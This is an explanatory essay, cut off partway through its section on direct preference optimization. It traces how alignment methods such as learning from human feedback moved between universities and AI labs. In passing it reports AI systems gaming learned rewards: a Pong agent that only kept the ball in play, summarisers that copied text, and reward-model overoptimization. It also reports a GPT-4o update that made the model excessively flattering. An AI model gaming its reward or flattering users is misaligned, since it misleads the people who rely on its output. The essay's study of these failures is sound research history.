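# How Alignment Ideas Move Between Universities and Frontier AI Labs

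## What counts as an idea moving between universities and labs?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This definition comes from the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), which divides the work into training systems to be aligned and then gathering evidence about whether they are. Researchers still disagree about what AI systems should be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that a system built only to carry out a person's expressed intentions has little guidance when it works too fast for anyone to direct it.

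Some alignment ideas started in universities and ended up in commercial products. Others moved in the opposite direction, and many went back and forth. Four have left enough of a record to trace closely: learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers; direct preference optimization, a simpler way of doing the same thing; sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal workings; and emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general. To say which way an idea moved, we first have to define who carried it and what counts as its arrival.

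### Three kinds of organisation

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Academic research is work whose main authors work or study at a university. *What should the roles of academia and industry be* (2021), a chapter from Stanford University's long-running AI100 study, describes how the two used to have fairly distinct roles, with academics doing basic research and teaching while companies did applied work and built products. The study's panel of researchers thought this distinction had already eroded by 2021.

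A fair amount of alignment research comes from outside both universities and labs. This third category, independent safety organisations, includes nonprofits such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and informal groups of researchers. They are separate from academia because most of them do not grant degrees, and their staff do not need journal publications to keep their jobs. They also differ from the labs in how much commercial pressure they face over their findings. AI100's panel, writing after a public dispute between Google and its AI ethics researchers, warned that a company can easily withdraw support from an ethics group whose findings conflict with its near-term business interests. A nonprofit has no product to protect, although it may well depend on a lab for access to the model it wants to test.

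### Some machine learning terms

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. After this initial training, the model can predict text but is not yet an assistant. If asked for the capital of Peru, it may answer, or it may continue with more quiz questions.

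Post-training is all the training that turns the raw predictor into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand well-written answers. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's outputs gets a numerical reward and training shifts the model towards outputs that score higher. Most of the difficulty is in deciding where the reward should come from.

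Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with each input, so researchers study them to learn what a model is doing at a given moment.

AI research relies on preprints, which are papers posted publicly before a journal or conference has reviewed them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, came out as a preprint in December 2025 and in a journal in 2026. Dating ideas by journal publication will put many of them a year late, and some in the wrong order.

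### Five stages of an idea

"Whose idea was it?" sounds like one question. It is closer to five, because an idea in this field can pass through five stages and a different group can lead at each:

1. First statement. Someone writes the idea down precisely enough for a stranger to try it.
2. Demonstration. Someone shows that it works, usually on a small model.
3. Scaling. Someone gets it to work on a large model, which often means changing it.
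4. Adoption. A company documents that it used the idea to train, test or monitor a model it released. Citing a paper about the idea does not count.
5. Outside testing. People with no part in the original work check whether the claims hold up.

Language models tend to flatter users by agreeing with their stated opinions. In an invented example, two doctoral students post a preprint in 2021 about a remedy they call blind grading. The model answers a question after reading the user's opinion. A second copy of the model, which never sees the opinion, grades the answer, and that grade becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. When the students train a small model this way, the share of answers that defer to the user's opinion falls from 40% to 10%.

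In 2023 a frontier lab tries blind grading on a model a thousand times larger. It fails at first because the grader gives high scores to long, confident answers, and the model learns to produce many of them. The lab's engineers add a penalty for length, reduce flattery to 5%, and state in the documentation for their next assistant that they trained it this way. In 2024 a nonprofit tests the released assistant and finds that it flatters users less than its predecessor did when they state their opinion outright, but just as much when they only hint at it, for example by mentioning their profession.

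The students first stated the idea and demonstrated it, so a historian of ideas would credit the university. An engineer would probably credit the lab, with some justice, because the published recipe did not work at scale until someone repaired it. A customer who wants to know what blind grading achieves would do best to start with the nonprofit's report. "The lab took a university idea" and "the lab made a toy idea work" are both fair descriptions of the same events, and they seem to conflict only because each leaves out which stage of the work it describes.

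Suppose that by 2025 university courses teach blind grading with the length penalty, using the lab's documentation, and students write theses on it. That version of the method is then moving from the lab to universities, even though the idea began in a university. I know of no rule for deciding whether the penalty made it a new idea or only a better version of the old one, so that is a matter of judgement.

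### What would show influence

Even if the lab's engineers had never mentioned the students, several kinds of evidence could connect the two groups, some much stronger than others.

An earlier publication date is the weakest evidence that an idea moved. If the students published first, they probably didn't copy the lab, but that doesn't show that the lab copied them. And they may still have copied the lab, because a lab can use a method for a year before publishing anything about it.

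A citation is somewhat better evidence, since it shows that the later authors knew of the earlier paper by the time they finished writing. But people also cite papers out of courtesy, to disagree with them, or because a reviewer insisted. An explicit statement that the method came from a particular paper is better still, because researchers get credit for originality and such an admission goes against their interest.

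Replication means repeating another group's experiment, on the same model or a different one, to see whether the result holds. It ranks above a stated debt to earlier work because it takes time and computing power, and because the people replicating an experiment must already know about it. Documented use in a released model ranks highest, because the idea has then changed something that people outside research rely on. Even so, if the lab's documentation describes blind grading without saying where it came from, we can tell that the lab adopted the idea but not where the idea originated.

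One reason an idea's origin can stay unclear is that universities and companies sometimes discover the same thing independently. Bikard (2018), in *Made in Academia*, collected 39 cases from science outside AI in which at least one university team and at least one company team published the same or a very similar discovery at around the same time. Across 479 patents, inventors were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than the matching paper from industry. Drawing on 50 interviews, Bikard argues that inventors pay less attention to university research because they expect it to be less useful to them. The 23% figure comes from patents outside AI and can't be assumed to hold for machine learning papers. But the study does show that universities and companies make matching discoveries, and that citations partly reflect whose work gets attention.

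*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska et al., 2023) uses a measure relevant to the same problem. Its "sparking factor" is the fraction of papers that use a given phrase among those that cite no earlier paper containing it. If 10,000 papers cite nothing that mentions blind grading and 20 of them mention it, the sparking factor is 0.2%. A high value is only a hint that the phrase can turn up without passing from paper to paper, because the measure also counts papers that borrowed the phrase without citing its source.

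The other ordinary reason is a common earlier source. The students and the engineers might both have read the same old statistics paper about graders who do not know whose work they are marking. This explanation remains good if the two versions share only what the old paper contained. It is no longer good if they also share a mistake or an arbitrary choice, such as an odd numerical setting, that does not appear in the old paper.

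### Papers with authors on both sides

Many papers come from both universities and companies, so they don't fit the assumption above that each paper belongs to one side. Giziński and colleagues note that such collaboration is widespread in AI, and that earlier studies usually either counted a paper as Big Tech if any author worked for a large technology company or classified it by its first author alone. They reject both rules as too crude and analyse joint papers as a separate group.

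A paper might have four authors: a doctoral student, listed first; a professor who also works part-time at a lab; and two full-time lab employees. It is a company paper under the any-author rule but an academic one under the first-author rule. AI100's chapter uses a third method, which gives each author an equal share and splits the share of anyone with two employers. That makes the paper five-eighths company and three-eighths university, which is more accurate but still doesn't show who had the idea.

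The choice of rule also changes the totals. With credit divided in this way, industry researchers contributed 21% of the papers at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The same chapter reports that nearly a third of papers at such conferences had at least one affiliation with a Fortune Global 500 company. That share is larger even though the list covers only the world's biggest firms by revenue.

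Ideas can also move when authors change jobs. The transparency index lists Kevin Klyman under Stanford University, but in October 2025, two months before the preprint appeared, he started a job at Google, one of the companies the index scores. A footnote discloses the move and states that the team had finalised the scores by then and that he took no further part. His case is unusual mainly because it is so well documented. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. If one of the two students had joined the lab in 2022, blind grading could have arrived there without anyone at the lab reading the preprint. It seems right to count that as movement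 from a university to a lab, but it would not show up in a citation count.

### What labs do not publish

The best evidence of influence is documented use in a released model, but labs document less than they once did. Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the 13 companies they assessed disclosed the stages of their training and the purpose of each stage, a smaller share than in earlier editions of the index. This decline is stronger evidence than the better-known fall in the average score, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, because the questions about training methods changed little, while 55 of the 100 questions overall were new and only 9 had stayed the same. The set of companies also changed, which limits the comparison.

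OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer on the 34 questions about data, computing power and training methods. IBM scored all 34, so a company that sells AI models can disclose this much, though IBM may have less to lose by doing so. Eight of the companies listed the safety measures they apply in post-training, three published evaluations of how well those measures work, and none released enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluations.

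Being able to download a model helps less in tracing ideas than one might hope. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's home page, shows that the five companies that release their model's weights score higher as a group than the eight that do not, but three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) are in the bottom half. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Anyone could download that model, but the weights alone would not show whose ideas went into training it.

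*On closed door safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states confidently, based on "multiple accounts", that frontier labs keep some safety research internal. With much less confidence, it suggests motives that include the commercial value of being known as the safe lab and a reluctance to give competitors a technique that also makes models more useful. The accounts are anonymous, so they are weak evidence of how much research stays hidden. The motives are plausible, and they would apply most strongly to the methods that work best.

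Because labs keep some work secret, universities can get too little credit for an idea or too much. Universities publish nearly everything, so when academics take up a lab's idea, the influence is usually visible. When a lab adopts an academic idea without saying so, the idea appears unused, so a list of documented adoptions is a minimum. But a lab may also have found a method first and kept it secret, in which case a university that publishes it later is wrongly credited with being first. Outsiders can sometimes correct the first kind of error when a later technical report or a former employee reveals the adoption. The second kind is harder to catch because nobody knows to look for it.

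## Where did learning from human feedback come from, and how did universities take it up?

Learning from human feedback is the easiest of the four ideas to trace, because the company researchers who made it famous named the academic work they built on. Its modern form began in universities between 2008 and 2011, as a way for people to train robots and game-playing programs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind got it to work with large neural networks in 2017, and OpenAI then applied it to language models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, universities took up the method again, in a version most of them could not have afforded to develop.

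### Training a program with two keys

In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually has to write the rule that computes the reward. This is easy for a game with a score but much harder for a robot scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to compute "well scrambled" from the robot's sensors. One solution is to have a person watch the robot and judge how well it does.

Knox and Stone built a system of this kind, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), at the University of Texas at Austin. They proposed it in a 2008 conference paper, *TAMER*, and described it again in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A trainer watches the program act and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. The program uses these key presses to fit a model that predicts how much approval each available action would earn,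 then takes the action with the highest prediction.

Some earlier systems had used the person's signal directly as the reward. One was Cobot, a software character in an online chat world, developed at AT&T's research laboratory around 2000. Stone was one of its authors, so the university work also has roots in industry. TAMER instead learned a separate model of the trainer, and that approach lasted. The model lets the program keep acting when the trainer stops pressing keys and handle situations the trainer has never judged. Today's reward models, which predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, do a similar job.

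TAMER picks the action its trainer would like best now, without planning ahead. Knox and Stone reasoned that it doesn't need to plan because an attentive trainer already considers an action's consequences when judging it. This approach suits Tetris, where a person can judge each falling piece. In their second test, a simulated car rocking its way out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so it spread the credit for each of the trainer's key presses over the actions it had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

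Human feedback helped programs learn Tetris quickly, but it did not make them very good at the game. Nine people trained programs to play, and after two practice runs their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. The nearest comparable program needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that search through many complete strategies did far better in the end. One reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, although it had learned nothing in the first 500.

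### Comparisons in place of scores

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, so that the same move earns approval early on but not later. Comparisons are less affected by this, because a stricter trainer can still tell which of two attempts is better. Learning from such comparisons became known as preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit two European groups with introducing it independently in 2011.

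Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, working in Paris, designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with robot swarms in mind. People usually know what a swarm should achieve but not how each robot should move, so they cannot demonstrate the right behaviour, but they can watch two attempts and say which went better. In each round, the robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program fits an estimate of quality to the rankings, and the robot uses that estimate to practise until it has a new behaviour worth showing.

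In a maze, the robot reached its goal after showing the expert 39 behaviours on average. When the researchers removed the learned estimate and relied on the expert's rankings alone, it needed 140. Most of the reduction came from discarding poor candidates before the expert saw them. These were simulations, though, and the preferences followed a fixed rule that favoured whichever behaviour got closer to the goal or arrived sooner.

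In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues in Marburg and Darmstadt started from a different complaint, that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. Their example was a study of medical treatment that scored a patient's death as −60. There is no medical reason to choose −60 over −600, yet the choice affects what the program learns. Their program learned to rank the actions available in each situation from comparisons between pairs of actions. In the first of their two case studies, those comparisons came from simulated play, so no person took part there either.

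By 2011, academics had developed most of the components of learning from human feedback, but in separate projects, all on small tasks. TAMER learned a model of human trainers' judgements, while the preference papers used comparisons made by rules or simulations instead of people.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind added

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined comparisons made by real people with large neural networks. The six authors came from OpenAI and DeepMind. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two later papers from the Paris group, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) and a 2014 sequel, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They claimed scale as their own contribution.

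The Paris group's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and a reward built from features the researchers chose by hand, while the 2017 tasks included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games that the program had to learn from the screen.

Three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in its environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a neural network predicts.
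2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The system retrains the reward network to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The network has to assign a reward to each moment, although the person only ever compares whole clips. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is then

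P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the totals are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. It is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the second. Training then shifts the predicted rewards to make the observed answer more likely. In this example, the unexpected answer has about 2.7 times as strong an effect on those rewards as the expected one.

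Only the gap between the totals matters. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the learned rewards have no natural zero, and the researchers rescaled them before training the agent. Under the plain formula, one mistaken click could also produce a large loss, about 10 if the gap were 10. People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

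The formula doesn't help trace who influenced whom, because anyone could have taken it from the statistics literature. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's score, since people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

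The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. This was closer to the method's purpose, because nobody had a reward function for backflips.

The evidence had gaps. Each learning curve for human feedback came from a single run, while the curves it was compared with averaged three or five runs. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflips. Even so, the low cost made the approach attractive. The researchers estimated about $25 of computing for an Atari game and about $36 of labour for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage.

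They also found that when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the goal, and the agent exploited what the network had missed. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play indefinitely.

University researchers were not far behind. *Deep TAMER* (2017), also co-written by Stone, extended the Texas method to high-dimensional inputs three months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, which it cited. Universities could still do work of this size in 2017, but language models made that much harder.

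### From robots to chatbots

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended learning from human feedback to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text. People preferred the writing of a model fine-tuned with 5,000 of these choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the target was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description.

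Summarising was harder. After 60,000 human judgements, the models had become what the authors call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. The judges preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences. The authors suspected that some judges were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. On one summarising task, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the authors agreed with their paid judges only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time.

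A language model under this kind of training can drift into text that the reward model scores highly and no person would want to read. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is the reward model's score for an answer, the reward used in training is

R = r − β × ln(new model's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take an invented case in which the reward model gives an answer 3.0, β is 0.1, and the new model is 1,000 times as likely to write that answer as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is 0.69 and the reward falls to 2.31. An answer that is only slightly better according to the reward model is no longer worth a large change in behaviour.

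Ziegler and colleagues credit this penalty to papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues from 2017 and 2019. Jaques was then a doctoral student at MIT who also worked with Google's AI researchers, so the penalty can't be clearly credited to either universities or labs. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful, and discourages the model from giving the same answer every time.

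Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged a concurrent paper by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who were based mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Böhm's group also learned a reward for summaries from human ratings and trained a model against it, using 2,500 rated summaries where OpenAI used 60,000 judgements. The two efforts look like the simultaneous discoveries that Bikard collected from other sciences.

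In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI fixed much of what had gone wrong the year before, partly by working more closely with their human judges. They trained the judges carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. This agreement reached 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. The team also collected comparisons in large batches and used GPT-3-style models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

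People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because training on feedback had led the models to write longer summaries. When the comparison was corrected for length, people still preferred summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human ones about 65% of the time. OpenAI released the 64,832 comparisons it had collected, and the Stanford group that developed direct preference optimization later ran one of its main tests on the same summarising task.

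Ouyang and many of the same colleagues then widened the task from summaries to whatever users asked for. Their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, with the drift penalty, to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

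In early 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its paid service. It released ChatGPT that November and said in the announcement that it had used the same method as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) to papers and announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. The 2017 paper that many people now cite as the founding work on RLHF used the older academic vocabulary of preferences. Anyone who searches for the idea by its current name will therefore find that it began in companies.

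### How universities took it back up

Universities adopted the new name, RLHF, along with the method. Kaufmann and colleagues, at universities in Munich and Kunshan, surveyed RLHF and treated preference-based reinforcement learning as one part of it. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both that survey and the 2011 paper from Marburg and Darmstadt, so for him, at least, the companies' method was familiar work on a larger scale.

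To experiment with learning from human feedback, academics needed a capable model to start from and a supply of human judgements. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose weights researchers could obtain, and replaced the human judges with prompted OpenAI models. Each comparison was roughly 50 times cheaper than one made by a paid crowdworker.

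To check whether simulated judges lead to the same conclusions as real ones, the group also trained models on 10,000 real human comparisons. The training methods ranked almost the same with real judges as with simulated ones. Reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used raised a model's win rate against one of OpenAI's own models by about 10 percentage points.

When a single, consistent AI judge supplied the feedback, training harder against the reward model kept improving the results, but with feedback from real people the results improved and then got worse. The Stanford group reproduced the human pattern only after it varied the simulated judges and flipped a quarter of their answers at random. Human feedback was evidently difficult partly because the judges disagreed and made mistakes.

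AlpacaFarm let university groups cheaply compare methods for learning from human feedback, which researchers outside the AI labs had not been able to do. But the comparisons still relied on Meta's model weights and on preference judgements from OpenAI's models.

Academics could work on theory independently, since it needs no such supplies. In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan at Berkeley studied when learning from comparisons can be expected to work. They assumed that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward has a simple linear form. Under those conditions, the usual way of fitting a reward model converges on the true reward as comparisons accumulate. A system trained to maximise the fitted reward can still do badly, because training will push it towards answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward estimates for those may be far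 too high. The researchers propose using a pessimistic, or low, estimate of the reward wherever data are sparse.

The weak point of standard preference learning is its assumption that all judges share one reward. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, at Berkeley and MIT, showed that when judges differ in ways the data do not record, the method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it wins across all its comparisons.

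In an invented example, 60 of 100 judges rank answer A above B and B above C, while the other 40 rank B above C and C above A. If all 100 judge every pair, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. A reward model fitted to these data scores B highest, although 60 of the judges prefer A to B. That result may be a sensible compromise or unfair to the majority, depending on what the answers are about. A company that trains on pooled comparisons has, perhaps without noticing, chosen a voting rule.

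The broadest academic response was a critique, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Stephen Casper, Xander Davies, Claudia Shi and colleagues published in 2023. The lead authors were at MIT, Harvard and Columbia. They sorted the problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the system trained against it. They also separated problems that better RLHF might solve from those they considered fundamental. For example, they considered it fundamental that people cannot reliably judge work that is too hard for them to check, and that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree. They argued that companies should treat RLHF as one safeguard among several and disclose more about how they use it.

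The companies' own papers had already reported some of these problems. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks in the judging, and the Pong agent of 2017 had exploited a flawed reward network. The critique added a judgement about which problems further engineering would not fix, which is harder for a company selling the product to publish. It is still a judgement, and there is reason to hesitate before calling a problem with human feedback fundamental, because careful training of judges raised agreement considerably between 2019 and 2020.

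### Two company results that academics extended

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the exploitation problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of a human to label data for smaller reward models. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores for the output kept rising, but the large model's scores rose, flattened and then fell.

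For the simplest method, which draws many answers and keeps the one that the reward model likes best, they found that the true score follows

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the system has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the drift penalty). The curve peaks at d = α / 2β, after which more optimisation does harm. Larger reward models pushed the peak further out. The drift penalty, in their experiments, gave no better trade-off than simply stopping earlier.

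Thomas Coste and colleagues, mostly at Cambridge, extended this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They corrupted 25% of the training labels to make the setting more realistic, then trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model is unlikely to get a high score from all of them. This practically eliminated the decline with the keep-the-best method, and also with reinforcement learning when they added a small drift penalty. Their stand-in for human judgement was a reward model released with AlpacaFarm, so one university's tools enabled another to extend a company's result. The 2017 paper had also averaged several reward networks, although mainly to get a better estimate and to find informative questions.

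Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in 2022, replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from a model. In the first phase, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and the team fine-tunes the model on the revisions. In the second phase, a model compares pairs of answers using such principles, and its choices train the reward model. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, while a model supplied about 183,000 for harmlessness. Human judgement about harm moved from thousands of individual choices into a short list of principles that outsiders can read.

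Academics have both tested this approach and reversed it. Archit Sharma and colleagues at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute reported in 2024 that much of the benefit of AI feedback in popular open recipes came from using a weaker model to write the example answers and a stronger one to judge. When the stronger model also wrote the examples, simple imitation often did as well as the full procedure. This does not undermine Anthropic's own results, since Anthropic did not rely on a stronger outside model. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Arduin Findeis and colleagues, again including Kaufmann and Hüllermeier, started from a set of human comparisons and extracted written principles that would let a model reproduce them.

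### Where human feedback stands in 2026

RLHF was once nearly all of post-training and is now only one part of it. The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and programming, a computer can provide the reward by checking the answer or running the code, without a person or a reward model that could be fooled. DeepSeek's training method for R1, published in January 2025, used such checks for reasoning, then used reward models trained on preferences to make general answers helpful and harmless.

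Human feedback is therefore still used for qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone, tact and what to refuse, though AI judges have taken over some of that too. It can also make models worse in these areas. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. It is hard to tell from outside how much human comparison goes into the leading models of 2026, because many companies disclose little about their training.

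### Who led each stage

University researchers were the first to propose learning from human feedback. Researchers in Texas proposed learning a model of a trainer's judgements, and groups in Paris, Marburg and Darmstadt proposed using comparisons. Universities also led in demonstrating these ideas on small problems, and TAMER did so with real people.

Companies scaled up learning from human feedback. OpenAI and DeepMind did this together in 2017, and OpenAI then applied the method to language models largely by itself, although researchers in Darmstadt had a smaller version of the same idea at the same time. OpenAI also led adoption, with InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

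Universities have done most of the outside testing of learning from human feedback since 2023, and the companies' models and data made much of that testing possible. Over-optimization is a partial exception, because OpenAI documented this weakness, the most serious in its own method, before academics had the means to measure it.

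## How did direct preference optimization get from Stanford into lab models?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Six researchers at Stanford published it in May 2023, after testing it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Fourteen months later, Meta reported that it had used DPO to train Llama 3. In between, two organisations outside universities and frontier labs, Hugging Face (a company that hosts open AI models) and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a nonprofit in Seattle), got DPO working on larger models and published their settings.

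### Why the labs' recipe was expensive

The last step of OpenAI's recipe for RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017 and which became the labs' usual choice. In *SLiC-HF*, a Google paper, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) worked out what PPO had required for OpenAI's 2020 summarising system. The system used four networks of the same size: the model in training, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model for the drift penalty, and a value network, which estimates how good an answer will be when it is only partly written. At 6 billion parameters each and two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 48 gigabytes, and training needs additional memory.

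The model also had to write about a million new summaries throughout training, in batches of 512. It could start each batch only after being updated on the previous one, so extra computers sped up training only up to a point.

Good settings were also hard to find. Google's researchers compared their summaries with ones OpenAI had already produced instead of rebuilding OpenAI's system. The Stanford group tried a public dialogue model trained with PPO and found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat the model without that training. A university group with a few processors and no specialist in reinforcement learning had little chance of doing better.

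### How DPO avoids reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the goal of RLHF and changed the way to reach it. Fix one prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the model whose answers have the highest average value of

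r(y) − β × ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Earlier researchers had already shown that this problem has an exact solution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is the starting model with each answer made more or less likely according to its reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Then exp(r(y) / β) is 7.39 for the better answer and 1 for the other, so the best model gives the better answer 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, of the time.

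To check that nothing can beat p*, solve its formula for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β × ln Z

Substituting this into the original goal gives β × ln Z minus β times the average of ln(p(y) / p*(y)). Training cannot change Z. The average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the goal is highest when p equals p*.

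The exact solution is useless by itself, because nobody can compute Z for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 pieces. The Stanford group's contribution was to notice that preference learning never needs it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β × ln Z, and it cancels. What remains is a margin:

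margin = β × [ln(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

The predicted chance that the person would pick the preferred answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that chance. The formula needs only two models, the frozen starting model and the model in training, and the researchers already have both. During training, both models score existing answers, and neither has to write new ones.

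For example, training might raise the log-probability of the preferred answer in a pair by 2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and lower that of the rejected answer by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the predicted chance that the preferred answer beats the rejected one is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, when the model being trained and the reference model are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

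The more wrong the model still is about the pair, the stronger the update. The strength is proportional to one minus the predicted chance. That difference is 0.38 in the example and would be 0.62 if the margin were −0.5. The Stanford group found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

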